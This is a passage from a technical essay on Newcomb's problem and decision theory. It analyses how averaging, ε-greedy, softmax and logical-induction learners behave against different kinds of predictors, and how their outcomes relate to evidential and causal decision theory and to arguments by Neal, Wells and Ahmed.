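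Theorem 2 does not guarantee that the policy converges, and Theorem 3 guarantees only that every Newcomblike decision process with continuous rewards and transitions has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. The proof of Theorem 3 assigns to each policy the set of all policies that use only the best actions under it. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for showing that games have equilibria, then ensures that some policy belongs to its own set, which makes it strongly ratifiable. An agent may still never reach such a policy, as happens to some learners in Death in Damascus, where it is best to be unpredictable.

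If the agent abandons an action, its estimate for that action can stay wrong forever. In this case, Theorem 5 guarantees only that the limit is weakly ratifiable. Suppose an agent starts with estimates of zero for both actions, breaks the tie in favour of taking one box and never explores. Its policy is p = 1 from the first trial, so the opaque box is always full and its estimate for taking one box rises to 10. It earns the maximum, though it never learns that taking both boxes would have paid 15. An otherwise identical agent that broke the tie the other way would earn 5 on every trial. The first agent does well because of how it broke the tie, and experimenting would have lost it money in the long run.

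The payoffs determine how quickly a learner notices the difference between the actions. Suppose p stays at 0.5. With payoffs of 10 and 5, the standard deviation of a single reward is 5, as large as the gap between the action values. After eight trials of each action, the gap is twice the standard error of the difference between the averages. With the dollar payoffs, the gap is $1,000 and the standard deviation is $500,000, so reaching the same ratio takes two million trials of each action. Most learners with shorter records would rank the two actions largely by luck.

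### A predictor that sometimes foresees the draw

Some predictors lie between the two types. Suppose the predictor foresees the realised action with probability λ and fills the box accordingly. Otherwise it draws its forecast from the agent's policy, filling the box with probability p. The box is then full with probability λ + (1 − λ)p if the agent takes one box and (1 − λ)p if it takes both. The two probabilities differ by exactly λ, whatever the policy. The action values become:

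- One box: 10λ + 10(1 − λ)p
- Both boxes: 5 + 10(1 − λ)p

One-boxing is worth more than two-boxing when 10λ exceeds 5, which means λ is above 1/2. With the dollar payoffs, $1,000,000 × λ must exceed $1,000, so λ must be above 0.001. One-boxing would therefore be better even if the predictor foresaw the action in only one of every 500 trials and otherwise knew only the probabilities, although a learner would again need an enormous record to detect this.

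| Chance of foreseeing the draw (λ), with p = 0.5 | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.4 | 7 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

The average reward of the policy is 5 + 5p for every λ, because the opaque box is full on a fraction p of all trials and λ affects only which trials those are. Always taking one box is therefore the best policy. When λ is above 1/2, it is also the only strongly ratifiable policy, so a learner whose policy converges will converge to it and earn 10. When λ is below 1/2, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. When λ is exactly 1/2, the two actions have equal value and every policy is strongly ratifiable.

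The probability λ is different from a predictor's accuracy at reading the policy. In one experiment in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 1. A predictor with accuracy α between 0.5 and 1 forecasts one-boxing with probability (2α − 1)p + 1 − α, where p is the agent's probability of one-boxing. At α = 1 the forecast probability is p, and at α = 0.5 it is one half whatever the agent's policy. Always taking one box is the best policy when α is above 0.55.

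The agent in that experiment finds the best policy because it knows the payoffs and α and compares whole policies. A frequency learner would not find it, even at α = 1. The forecast never depends on which action is drawn, so taking both boxes is worth 1 more than taking one at every α. A predictor that reads the policy more accurately raises the reward for a policy of one-boxing but gives the learner no reason to adopt it.

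### Whether the learner now follows causal decision theory

EDT, like CDT, advises an agent that knows its own policy to take both boxes here, so a learner that does this and forgoes the larger prize is not necessarily a causal decision theorist. Suppose an evidential decision theorist knows that she takes one box with probability 0.9 and that the predictor knows this too. The box is full with probability 0.9, and she learns nothing more about it from the action she draws. Her expected utilities are 9 for one box and 14 for both, which are the values that the learner's averages approach while p stays at 0.9. CDT gives the same figures because it also uses a probability of 0.9 for both actions.

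Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, makes a similar point about people who randomise. He imagines a population in which half the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the groups apart and forecasts each participant's more likely choice is right 80% of the time. A participant who has settled on 0.8 can infer that the predictor forecast one-boxing. The opaque box must then be full, so she can expect $1,000,000 from taking one box and $1,001,000 from taking both. Neal argues that EDT has to use probabilities conditional on everything the agent knows, which here includes her own decision to randomise.

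If the agent does not know her policy, her action is evidence about it. Suppose she thinks her probability of taking one box is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.05. Taking one box makes the first policy much more likely and raises her probability of a full box to 90.5%, whereas taking both lowers it to 9.5%. Her expected utilities are 9.05 for one box and 5.95 for both, so EDT recommends one box. The learner has no beliefs about its policy, but it follows one while compiling its record. If that policy stays fixed, the record matches what an evidential theorist who knows the policy would expect. In the related "tickle defence", defenders of EDT argue that an agent who knows her own inclinations learns nothing further from acting on them.

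EDT again recommends one-boxing if the agent chooses the policy, because the expected reward given policy p is 5 + 5p, which is highest at p = 1. Neal, who takes this version from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, notes that EDT recommends p = 1 and CDT recommends p = 0. The causal theorist treats the contents of the box as already settled. If the box is full with some fixed probability f, the expected reward from choosing p is 10f + 5(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0. If she could set her policy before the predictor read it, the policy would help cause the contents of the box, and CDT would also recommend p = 1.

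A causal theorist could object that Bell and colleagues' problem isn't Newcomb's problem. Neal's conditions for a standard Newcomb problem require that nothing the agent knows should change how accurate she expects the predictor to be, given each action. Unpredictable randomisation violates that condition, as his example shows. The objection is fair, and it limits what we can conclude from the learner's two-boxing. The two-boxing shows that a frequency learner need not become a one-boxer, but it doesn't favour either description of the learner, because EDT and CDT agree once the policy is known.

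The intermediate predictor provides a better test. Let the payoffs be 10 and 5, let λ be 0.6, and suppose an evidential theorist knows that her policy has p = 0.5. She calculates an expected payoff of 8 for one box and 7 for both, so she takes one. A causal theorist holds fixed the probability that the box is full and expects 5 more from both boxes, so she takes both. The learner's average payoffs approach 8 and 7, so it favours one box. At every value of λ, while the policy stays fixed, these averages approach the evidential expected utilities of an agent that knows its policy. They approach the causal expected utilities only when λ is zero. The learner therefore takes both boxes from a policy-tracking predictor because its action carries no information about the box, not because it has no effect on the box.

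### Randomisation and the sampling seed

*The law of effect, randomization and Newcomb's problem* (Oesterheld, 2018) addresses a gap in the law of effect, which does not specify what an agent should repeat after a good outcome. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that draws its actions at random could credit a full box to the action it drew or to the probabilities it drew from. The learners in Oesterheld's 2021 paper with Bell and colleagues choose actions according to a policy but assign values only to the actions, so they never credit the policy.

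Nozick avoided the issue in 1969 by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if the participant randomises. Neal considers this restriction unmotivated and compares it to penalising participants who use logarithms while thinking. A learner that explores randomises on every trial, including those on which it happens to take one box. Under Nozick's rule, it would therefore always find the opaque box empty and would learn to take both boxes.

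A process that seems random to the agent may not be random to the predictor. Neal gives the example of a person who decides to take one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She probably doesn't know whether the sum is even until she adds them up, but a predictor who anticipated the method and had her number could work it out in advance. The prediction would still match her action, even though the choice would feel like a coin toss to her.

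A language model, for example, computes a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and the software then draws one using pseudo-random numbers determined by a starting value called the seed. Suppose a model plays Newcomb's problem by answering "one" or "both". A predictor with the model's weights, the prompt and the seed can repeat the calculation, including the draw, and obtain the answer the model will give. Without the seed, it can calculate only the probability of each answer.

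The first predictor has λ = 1 and the second has λ = 0. If an averaging learner controlled the model's probabilities, kept exploring and settled down, it would learn to answer "one" with the first predictor and "both" with the second, even though the model and the boxes were the same. A predictor that obtained the seed on 60% of trials and simulated the model with a fresh seed on the rest would have λ = 0.6. With payoffs of 10 and 5, that is high enough for the learner to favour "one".

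At a sampling temperature of zero, the model would always give its more probable answer, whatever the seed, and both predictors would know that answer in advance. But the learner would have no rewards from the other answer to average, so it could not learn whether switching would increase its reward.

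## Occasional random actions

An ε-greedy learner usually takes the action with the best average but occasionally acts at random. Consider a predictor that knows which action the learner favours before each trial but cannot foresee when it will act at random. The favoured action is the learner's intention, and a random choice made in its place is an override. The predictor fills the opaque box if the learner intends to take one box and leaves it empty if the learner intends to take both. This predictor is policy-tracking, because the intention determines the probability of each action and the predictor knows nothing more about which action will be drawn. Its predictions are still correct on most trials because overrides are rare.

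### Two comparisons from one record

Suppose the learner faces this predictor 20,000 times and intends to take one box on half of the trials and both boxes on the other half. On 10% of trials, a fair coin takes over and picks the action. Half the time, the coin picks what the learner intended anyway. On average, the record looks like this:

| Intention | Chosen by | Action | Trials | Payoff per trial |
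|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Learner | One box | 9,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Coin | One box | 500 | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Coin | Both boxes | 500 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | Learner | Both boxes | 9,000 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | Coin | Both boxes | 500 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | Coin | One box | 500 | $0 |

Across all trials, the average payoff is $950,000 for taking one box and $51,000 for taking both. EDT assigns these expected values when the predictor is right 95% of the time, and the forecast matches the action on 95% of these trials.

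Sorting the trials by intention reverses the ranking, because two-boxing paid $1,000 more in each group. When the learner intended to take one box, taking one paid $1,000,000 and taking both paid $1,001,000. When it intended to take both, taking one paid nothing and taking both paid $1,000.

Over all trials, one-boxing has the higher average only because the learner's intention varied. If it had intended to take one box on all 20,000 trials, its averages would have been $1,000,000 for one box and $1,001,000 for both. But very little variation is needed to reverse that order. At this rate of overrides, the two averages are equal if the learner intends to take both boxes on about one trial in 19,000, and one-boxing has the higher average if it does so somewhat more often.

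EDT agrees with the tally of all trials if the agent considers both intentions equally likely. If she knows which intention she has, EDT agrees with the sorted comparison. CDT recommends taking both boxes in either case.

### Overrides as experiments

People who choose to take a medicine may be healthier or sicker than people who do not, so comparing the two groups can mislead researchers about the medicine's effect. Researchers avoid this problem by assigning the medicine at random. In the boxes example, the learner's intention is like the patients' health because it influences the action and also determines, through the forecast, what is in the opaque box.

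The coin flip does not depend on the agent's intention. It selected one box on 1,000 trials and both boxes on another 1,000, and the opaque box was full on half of the trials in each group. The average payoffs are $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both, and the $1,000 difference is the causal effect of also taking the transparent box. A learner that recorded only these trials would therefore estimate the quantity that CDT maximises and would take both boxes.

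This simple comparison works only if the coin can also pick the intended action. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) describes such a rule, called ε-greedy, in which the learner occasionally picks at random, with equal probability, among all its actions. Under Bell and colleagues' rule, the random action is never the intended one. Every random one-boxing trial therefore happens when the learner intended to take both boxes, so it pays nothing, while every random two-boxing trial pays $1,001,000. Comparing these trials would exaggerate the benefit of two-boxing about a thousandfold. Under this rule, an experimenter must compare each random trial with deliberate trials in which the learner had the same intention.

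The predictor must also be unable to foresee the coin flip. If it could, and filled the opaque box exactly when the flip was going to result in one-boxing, the trials decided by the coin would pay $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. An experimenter who trusted the randomisation would conclude that taking one box causes the money to be there, although the predictor had filled the box in advance.

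### An ε-greedy learner with plain averages

The frequency learner keeps one average per action and does not record its intentions. Suppose it departs from its intention on 5% of trials, as under Bell and colleagues' rule, and starts with an estimate of zero for each action. It breaks the initial tie in favour of taking one box, and does so on the first trial.

| Event | Payoff | Average for one box | Average for both boxes | Next intention |
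|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, one-boxing as intended | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | None yet | One box |
| First random two-boxing trial | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Both boxes |
| Two-boxing as intended | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $501,000 | One box |
| 999 more random two-boxing trials | $1,001,000 each | $1,000,000 | $1,000,001 | Both boxes |
| Two-boxing as intended | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $999,004 | One box |

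The first random two-boxing trial makes taking both boxes look better, so the learner switches to two-boxing. The predictor foresees the new intention and leaves the opaque box empty. One such trial halves the average payoff from two-boxing, and the learner switches back.

A random two-boxing trial pays $1,000 more than the one-boxing average, while a deliberate one pays $999,000 less, so it takes 999 random trials to offset one deliberate trial. After the first deliberate trial, 998 further random trials make the two averages equal, and one more makes the two-boxing average higher. The same number is needed after every later switch to deliberate two-boxing.

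At an override rate of 5%, collecting 999 random two-boxing trials takes about 20,000 trials, so the learner intends to take both boxes on roughly one trial in 20,000 and one box on the rest. Its average reward is about $1,000,000 per trial, because the bonuses from the random two-boxing trials offset the loss from the occasional deliberate one. The table omits the rare case in which an override makes the learner take one box when it intended to take both. The learner then finds nothing and its one-boxing average falls slightly, but this seldom affects later trials.

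A learner that starts by taking both boxes receives $1,000 on the first trial and continues to favour two-boxing. Whenever it takes one box by chance, the opaque box is empty because the predictor foresaw that it intended to take both. Its average payoff from one-boxing therefore stays at zero, and it never comes to prefer one-boxing. It earns about $950 per trial, even though it has the same learning rule, predictor and exploration rate as the learner that earns a million.

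Even a learner that initially intends to take one box can end up in this position. Suppose an override makes it take both boxes on the first trial. It receives $1,001,000 and has no record of one-boxing, so it intends to take both from then on. Its average payoff for two-boxing falls towards $1,000 but stays above its average for one-boxing, which is zero because the random one-boxing trials pay nothing. This happens to one in twenty of the learners that start out intending to take one box.

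High initial estimates can prevent the problem. Suppose the learner starts with an estimate of $2,000,000 for each action and replaces it with the first payoff it receives from that action. If it takes both boxes first and receives $1,000, it will then intend to take one box, because its estimate for that action is still $2,000,000. The predictor foresees this and fills the box, so the learner's average for one-boxing becomes $1,000,000. Random one-boxing trials could not have produced that average while the learner intended to take both boxes.

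### Policies that keep switching and shares that settle

The one-boxing learner is consistent with Theorem 2, under which a learner that keeps exploring can settle only on a ratifiable policy. One-boxing is not ratifiable here, but the learner never settles on any policy, because its random two-boxing trials keep making it switch.

The share of one-boxing trials can still approach 100%. Suppose the probability of an override on trial n is 1/√n, so exploration fades but never stops. By trial T, the learner has made about 2√T random choices. It intends to take both boxes after the first random two-boxing trial, then again at around trial 250,000 and trial one million. By then it has taken one box on about 99.8% of trials. The switches continue forever, but they become so rare that they hardly affect the share.

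Oesterheld's proof that the law of effect leads to EDT does not apply to this learner, because the learner finds a full box when it two-boxes at random and an empty one when it two-boxes intentionally.

Bell and colleagues prove three results about the long-run shares of actions. They consider a single repeated decision and an agent whose probability of taking an action with the best estimate approaches 1. Let q_a(b) be the expected reward of action b for an agent whose policy is always to take a. In the dollar version of Newcomb's problem, the values are:

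| Policy | Reward for taking one box | Reward for taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Always one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Always both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

If the shares converge, q_a(a) must be the same for every action a whose share stays above zero (Theorem 7). That is, all the actions the agent keeps taking regularly must be equally good when it takes them reliably. Always taking one box pays $1,000,000 and always taking both pays $1,000, so if the agent's shares converge, one action must end up with a share of 100%, and a split such as 70% and 30% is impossible.

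Theorem 8 adds a condition for cases in which several actions keep a positive share. For each such action a, there must be another action b with q_a(b) at least as high as q_a(a). Otherwise, whenever a had the best estimate, exploration would only confirm that the alternatives were worse, and the agent could keep taking a forever. Newcomb's problem doesn't need this condition, because Theorem 7 already rules out a lasting split. The condition does matter in a game where the agent receives 2 for matching a predictor's forecast and nothing for a mismatch. Always choosing A and always choosing B both earn 2, so Theorem 7 would allow a split. Theorem 8 rules it out, because the agent receives nothing when it departs from either habit.

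Theorem 9 concerns an action b that the agent keeps trying but whose share falls to zero. It assumes that nearly all of the exploratory trials of b occur while the agent is mostly taking one of the actions with a positive share. By Theorem 7, those actions all have the same value U when the agent takes them reliably. Then at least one of the following must hold:

- q_a(b) is no higher than U for some action a with a positive share, so b looks no better when the agent explores it.
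- q_b(b) is below U, so b is worse once the agent takes it reliably.

Both of the learner's possible histories satisfy Theorem 9. If the share of one-boxing approaches 100%, U is $1,000,000. Two-boxing then pays $1,001,000 when the learner explores it, but only $1,000 when the learner adopts it. If the share of two-boxing approaches 100%, U is $1,000, and one-boxing pays nothing when the learner explores it. The theorems therefore permit both outcomes, and the starting record determines which one occurs.

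### Recent-weighted averages and softmax choice

If a learner gives more weight to recent rewards, its estimates recover sooner from a low one. With a constant step size of 0.1, a deliberate two-boxing trial lowers the estimate for two-boxing from about $1,000,000 to about $900,000. Each random two-boxing trial then closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and $1,001,000, so the estimate passes $1,000,000 again after 44 such trials, compared with 999 for plain averages.

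At an override rate of 5%, the learner now intends to take both boxes about once in 900 trials instead of once in 20,000. With a step size of 1, it would remember only the latest payoff from each action and would follow almost every random two-boxing trial with a deliberate one. Its share of one-boxing trials would still approach 100% if the rate of random actions gradually fell to zero, because there would be roughly one deliberate two-boxing trial for each random one. Giving recent payoffs more weight does not help a learner that started with two-boxing, since all its one-boxing trials pay nothing.

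Softmax choice changes the outcome more, because a softmax learner can pass through every probability between almost always taking one box and almost always taking both, whereas an ε-greedy learner jumps from one to the other. With payoffs of 10 and 5 and a predictor that knows the learner's exact probability of one-boxing, two-boxing is always worth 5 more than one-boxing. If the temperature falls slowly enough for the estimates to keep up with the changing policy, the softmax learner takes one box about 27% of the time at a temperature of 5, 8% at a temperature of 2 and 0.7% at a temperature of 1. It ends up taking both boxes and earning 5 per trial, while an ε-greedy learner that started with one-boxing would earn close to 10.

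In Bell and colleagues' simulations of a different prediction problem, softmax agents also reliably reached a ratifiable policy when the temperature fell slowly enough. Early luck matters more when cooling is fast, because if one-boxing happens to have the better average when the temperature drops, the learner may start taking one box almost every time before it has measured the difference. With the dollar payoffs, cooling would have to be extremely slow. At a temperature of $10,000, two-boxing's $1,000 advantage still leaves the probability of one-boxing at about 48%, and a learner near that probability needs millions of trials to detect the advantage.

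### Forced exploration in logical-induction agents

Contributors to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, have discussed a more sophisticated agent that also learns from rare random trials. It uses logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. The method resembles a market in which traders bet on whether statements are true. A computer program's output is a mathematical fact, so an agent can use the method to predict its own action and the utility that will follow. In the simplest design, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it, as EDT recommends.

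*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains why such an agent needs exploration. Suppose it can take $5 or $10, and its utility is the amount it takes. A trader with most of the market's money can bet that taking the $10 would turn out badly. If the agent then takes the $5, the bet is void, so the trader loses nothing and the agent never discovers the mistake. *Musings on Exploration* describes the usual remedy, which is to make the agent take any action it is sufficiently certain it will not take. The market then has to settle some of the bets about that action. With exploration, the agent learns to take the $10 on nearly every trial.

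The same remedy fails in a Newcomb-like version of the problem. *Two Major Obstacles* adds a much larger reward, which the agent receives if a predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor uses the same logical inductor as the agent, so neither can foresee an exploratory trial. On such a trial, the prediction is the same whether the agent takes the $5 or the $10, and taking the $10 pays more. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 almost always and misses the large reward. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes the same failure when the predictor has less computing power than the agent. The agent ends up with $1,000 per round instead of $1,000,000.

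An ε-greedy learner that started with one-boxing would do much better, although it is far cruder. The difference comes from how each agent uses its random trials. The logical-induction agent knows the prediction, or can estimate it as well as the predictor can, so it compares the two actions with the prediction held fixed. The ε-greedy learner averages random and deliberate two-boxing trials together, and a single deliberate trial outweighs hundreds of random ones. If a more powerful predictor could also foresee the random trials, taking the $5 at random would bring the large reward and taking the $10 would forfeit it. The logical-induction agent would then have evidence for taking the $5.

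*Two Major Obstacles* objects that an agent can take the same action either because it expects the action to be best or because its exploration rule forces it to. These two cases may differ in how long the agent takes to compute its choice and, more importantly, in how predictable the choice is. Exploration is also risky in practice, because an agent that makes many decisions may eventually try an action with disastrous results.

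The objection about predictability is correct in Newcomb's problem. For a learner that intends to take one box, a forced two-boxing trial pays $1,001,000, but two-boxing pays only $1,000 once the learner intends it. A causal theorist can reply that the forced trial measures what matters in a single choice, which is how much the second box adds when the contents of the first are already settled. But a learner uses the result to decide what to intend on later trials, and the forced trials contain no information about how the predictor responds to that intention.

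Exploration also stops being informative if the agent can tell when it is exploring. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* considers an agent that estimates each action's outcome by conditioning on that action. This works while the agent thinks it might be exploring, because every action then has nonzero probability. Once it has inferred whether it is exploring, some actions have probability zero, and it is unclear how to estimate their outcomes.

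Discarding the forced trials would remove the mismatch. In the record of 20,000 trials, the learner's own choices paid $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both, so a tally of those trials alone strongly favours one box. But the learner can make this comparison only after intending each action at least once. If it has only ever intended to take both boxes, it has no deliberate one-boxing trials to count, and random exploration cannot supply any.

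## Records pooled over changing policies or many people

A learner that keeps one average per action combines trials from every policy it has followed. If the predictor reads the policy, the opaque box is full more often under policies that favour one-boxing, and most one-boxing trials come from those policies. The action is then evidence about which policy was in force, and therefore about the box. The averages can thus favour one-boxing even though the predictor never foresees which action the policy will produce on a given trial.

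### Two policies in one tally

Suppose the boxes hold the payoffs 10 and 5, and the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, the learner's probability of one-boxing. The learner makes 1,000 trials with p = 0.9 and 1,000 with p = 0.1. On average, the record looks like this:

| Policy | One-boxing trials | Average for one box | Two-boxing trials | Average for both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
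| p = 0.9 | 900 | 9 | 100 | 14 |
| p = 0.1 | 100 | 1 | 900 | 6 |
| All trials | 1,000 | 8.2 | 1,000 | 6.8 |

Two-boxing pays 5 more under each policy, but one-boxing pays 1.4 more when all the trials are pooled. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It happens because nine-tenths of the one-boxing trials come from the policy under which the box was usually full.

The size of the effect depends on how much the policy varies. Let m be the mean of p across the trials and v its variance. Among one-boxing trials, the fraction with a full box is the average of p² divided by the average of p. The average of p² is m² + v, so this fraction is m + v/m. Among two-boxing trials, it is the average of p(1 − p) divided by 1 − m, which works out at m − v/(1 − m). The two averages are therefore:

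- One box: 10m + 10v/m
- Both boxes: 5 + 10m − 10v/(1 − m)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the lead of one-boxing:

10v/(m(1 − m)) − 5.

In the example, m is 0.5 and v is 0.16, so one-boxing leads by 6.4 − 5 = 1.4. If the policy never changes, v is zero and two-boxing leads by 5. The variance v is largest when each policy in the record either always one-boxes or always two-boxes. It then equals m(1 − m), and one-boxing leads by 5, as it would with a perfect predictor of actions.

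The ratio v/(m(1 − m)) is the correlation between taking one box and finding the opaque box full. It affects the averages in the same way as λ, the chance that a predictor foresees the draw. A learner that always used p = 0.5 against a predictor with λ = 0.64 would also average 8.2 and 6.8, so one cannot tell from the averages whether the predictor foresaw the draws or the learner changed its policy.

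With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when the ratio is above 1/2, which requires policies about as far apart as 0.86 and 0.14. With the dollar payoffs, the ratio only needs to exceed 0.001. A learner that took one box on 52% of trials in the first half of its record and 48% in the second half would expect one-boxing to pay $600 more, though it would need a very long record to detect this difference.

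Acting on the record also changes it. Suppose the learner in the table becomes ε-greedy and takes its favoured action 95% of the time. Its random two-boxing trials periodically make two-boxing look better, as they did with the dollar payoffs, so the learner keeps switching between the two actions. In the long run, it favours two-boxing on about 6% of trials, just enough variation to keep the two actions' average payoffs equal, and earns about 9.5 per trial. But if it had favoured two-boxing on more than about 94% of its past trials, the record would vary too little for one-boxing to have the higher average, and the learner would keep taking both boxes.

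The pooled averages of 8.2 and 6.8 match the expected utilities of an evidential theorist who thinks she is equally likely to be following either policy.

### The same calculation for different people

Nozick asks the reader to rely partly on other people's results. The formula applies to those results if p is each person's probability of one-boxing, the mean and variance are taken across people, and the predictor knows the person but cannot foresee the draw. If half the population always takes one box and the other half always takes both, the averages are 10 and 5. Nobody in this record has tried both actions, so it doesn't compare the two actions for the same person.

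Neal describes the same effect in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two embezzlers. Each can leave a $1,000,000 payment to her partner in place, or cancel it and take $1,000 for herself. If partners come at random from one population, cooperators are $1,000 poorer on average than defectors. Cooperators can be richer on average if there are several groups with different rates of cooperation and each embezzler's partner comes from her own group. With two equally large groups that cooperate 60% and 40% of the time, the ratio is 0.04 and cooperators are $39,000 richer on average, even though defecting earns $1,000 more within each group.

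### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have long asked two-boxers why, if they are so rational, they are not rich. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, presents this challenge as an inference to the best explanation. People who follow EDT in Newcomb's problem are richer on average than people who follow CDT, and the proposed explanation is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT does not. Wells prefers this version to a direct appeal to expected returns, because an action's expected return is its evidential expected utility, and causal theorists already deny that a rational agent should maximise that.

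Wells replies, developing a standard causalist defence, that one-boxers and two-boxers did not have the same opportunities. In his example, Bluecomb, an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the agent appears to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and usually receives $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both boxes and usually receives $1,000. Blue is much richer but gives up $1,000 every month for nothing. Wells argues that Newcomb's problem is similar if the predictor scans agents' brains for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. One-boxers are then rich because people with that property usually face a full box.

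Differences in wealth can still be good evidence of rationality when opportunities are equal. Wells imagines a box that contains either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill, depending on a fair coin toss. People who take the box for free gain $1,000 on average, while people who insist on paying $3,000 for it lose $2,000 on average. Both groups find the cheque equally often, so their choices explain the difference in wealth.

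In Bluecomb, a frequency learner's conclusion would depend on whose trials it used. Blue's and Green's combined results would favour one-boxing. If Green tried both actions and used only her own results, she would learn to two-box. EDT recommends two-boxing to her from the start, if she knows her eye colour.

Ahmed gives an evidentialist answer in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*. In a Frankfurt case, someone stands ready to force the agent to make a certain choice but never has to intervene, because the agent makes that choice anyway. Advocates of these cases typically claim that the agent had no opportunity to choose otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this claim cannot also excuse two-boxers by saying that they never had an opportunity to win more than $1,000. A causal theorist can avoid this conclusion by insisting that Ahmed's Frankfurt agents do have the relevant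 opportunities, so the argument makes Wells's defence harder to maintain but does not refute it.

Wells also tries to turn the wealth argument against EDT. He adds a predictor and a light to the problem with the cheque and the bill. The predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay for the box. It turns the light on if the box holds the cheque and the forecast is that the agent will take it for free. It turns the light off if the box holds the bill and the forecast is that the agent will pay. Otherwise a coin decides. The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay a $2,000 fee to choose without looking. With a perfect predictor, the expected payoffs conditional on each choice are:

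| Light | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take the box for free |
|---|---|---|
| On | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

An evidential theorist who looked at the light would pay for the box whatever she saw, and would lose $2,000 on average. She foresees this and pays the fee instead, which reduces her average loss to $1,000. A causal theorist looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. A fair coin fills the box for both of them, so Wells holds that they have equal opportunities. *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* disputes this use of the example, deriving four possible decision problems from it and arguing that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each.

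A frequency learner that kept separate averages for each colour of the light would converge on the figures in the table. If it also credited its decision to look with the final payoff, it would learn to pay the fee, as Wells's evidential theorist does. A learner that pooled the trials regardless of colour would have averages after looking of −$2,000 for paying and $1,000 for taking the box for free. It would then look at the light, take the box for free and earn $2,000 more per trial than the learner that used the colour.

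### Neal's feasible predictors

Neal argues in an August 2026 paper that the predictor in Newcomb's problem, which many philosophers regard as science fiction, could achieve useful accuracy with ordinary statistics about groups of people. Philosophy students probably take one box at a different rate from other people, just as they probably go to the cinema at a different rate. A predictor can sort participants by education, height or brain volume and estimate the share of one-boxers in each category.

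In one of his examples, 80% of participants belong to a category in which 5% take one box. The other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor forecasts the more common choice in each category, it correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. It can make both rates 77% by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one.

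Within each category, one-boxers and two-boxers are equally likely to find the opaque box full, so two-boxing pays $1,000 more on average. Averaged over everyone, however, one-boxers get about $770,000 and two-boxers about $231,000. A frequency learner would therefore take one box if it used everyone's results, but both boxes if it used results from only one category.

To collect the statistics, the predictor must first deceive people by running fake trials in which they believe it already has a certain accuracy, because their answers to a hypothetical question might differ from what they would do for real money. If it can't predict their choices that accurately, it repeats the trials with a lower claimed accuracy until it can achieve the accuracy it claims.

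A small experiment gives some reason to think this could work. In a study reported in 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people about a fictitious but supposedly successful prediction program. About 65% took one box. A simple rule based on the participants' earlier answers would have correctly predicted about 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures are probably too high, since the same 40 people's answers suggested the rule.

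### What the participant should believe

An observer can measure the predictor's accuracy by counting past successes. A participant also knows things about herself that may affect whether this accuracy applies to her. If she knows her category and how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for it, she learns nothing more about the box from her own choice, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. If she knows nothing about which category she belongs to, her probabilities match the overall frequencies, and EDT recommends taking only one.

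Neal also considers a participant who knows her category but not how its members tend to choose. Suppose there are two categories, the predictor's overall accuracy is 70%, and before taking that accuracy into account she considers every rate of one-boxing equally likely. If the categories are the same size, she should believe that the predictor is right about her with probability 0.7. If they contain 80% and 20% of participants, the probability is about 0.72 in the larger category and 0.63 in the smaller one. EDT still recommends one-boxing in all these cases, because each probability is above the threshold of 0.5005.

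Neal nevertheless argues that people should take both boxes when the predictor relies on categories. He supports this with a simpler, "impersonal" problem in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. Participants know that the share of one-boxers in their population is either 80% or 20%, but not which. Everyone's opaque box contains $1,000,000 if one-boxers are the majority and nothing otherwise. A participant who considers herself typical treats her own choice as evidence about the majority, so she expects $800,000 from taking one box and $201,000 from taking both. But in either population, two-boxers leave with exactly $1,000 more than one-boxers, so the "why ain'cha rich?" argument does not help one-boxers here.

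A frequency learner that used the results of one such population would take both boxes. An evidential theorist who saw the same results would too, since she could infer from them whether the boxes were full. If the results came from many populations, half with one share of one-boxers and half with the other, the average payoffs would be $800,000 for one-boxing and $201,000 for two-boxing. These equal the payoffs she expected before she knew which population she was in.

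Neal then extends the argument for taking both boxes to realistic predictors. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, whose descendants differ in religion, diet, reading and many other ways. A participant may have no idea which differences affect her choice or which the predictor uses. Neal argues that taking both boxes would be best if she knew all the causal connections, whatever they were, so it is also best when she does not know them. He quotes an evidentialist reply from Ahmed's 2014 book, which is that learning this kind of information changes the decision problem, because her action is evidence about the box before she learns it but not afterwards. They disagree about whether the comparison within each category should guide someone who does not know her category.

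### A predictor that simulates the participant

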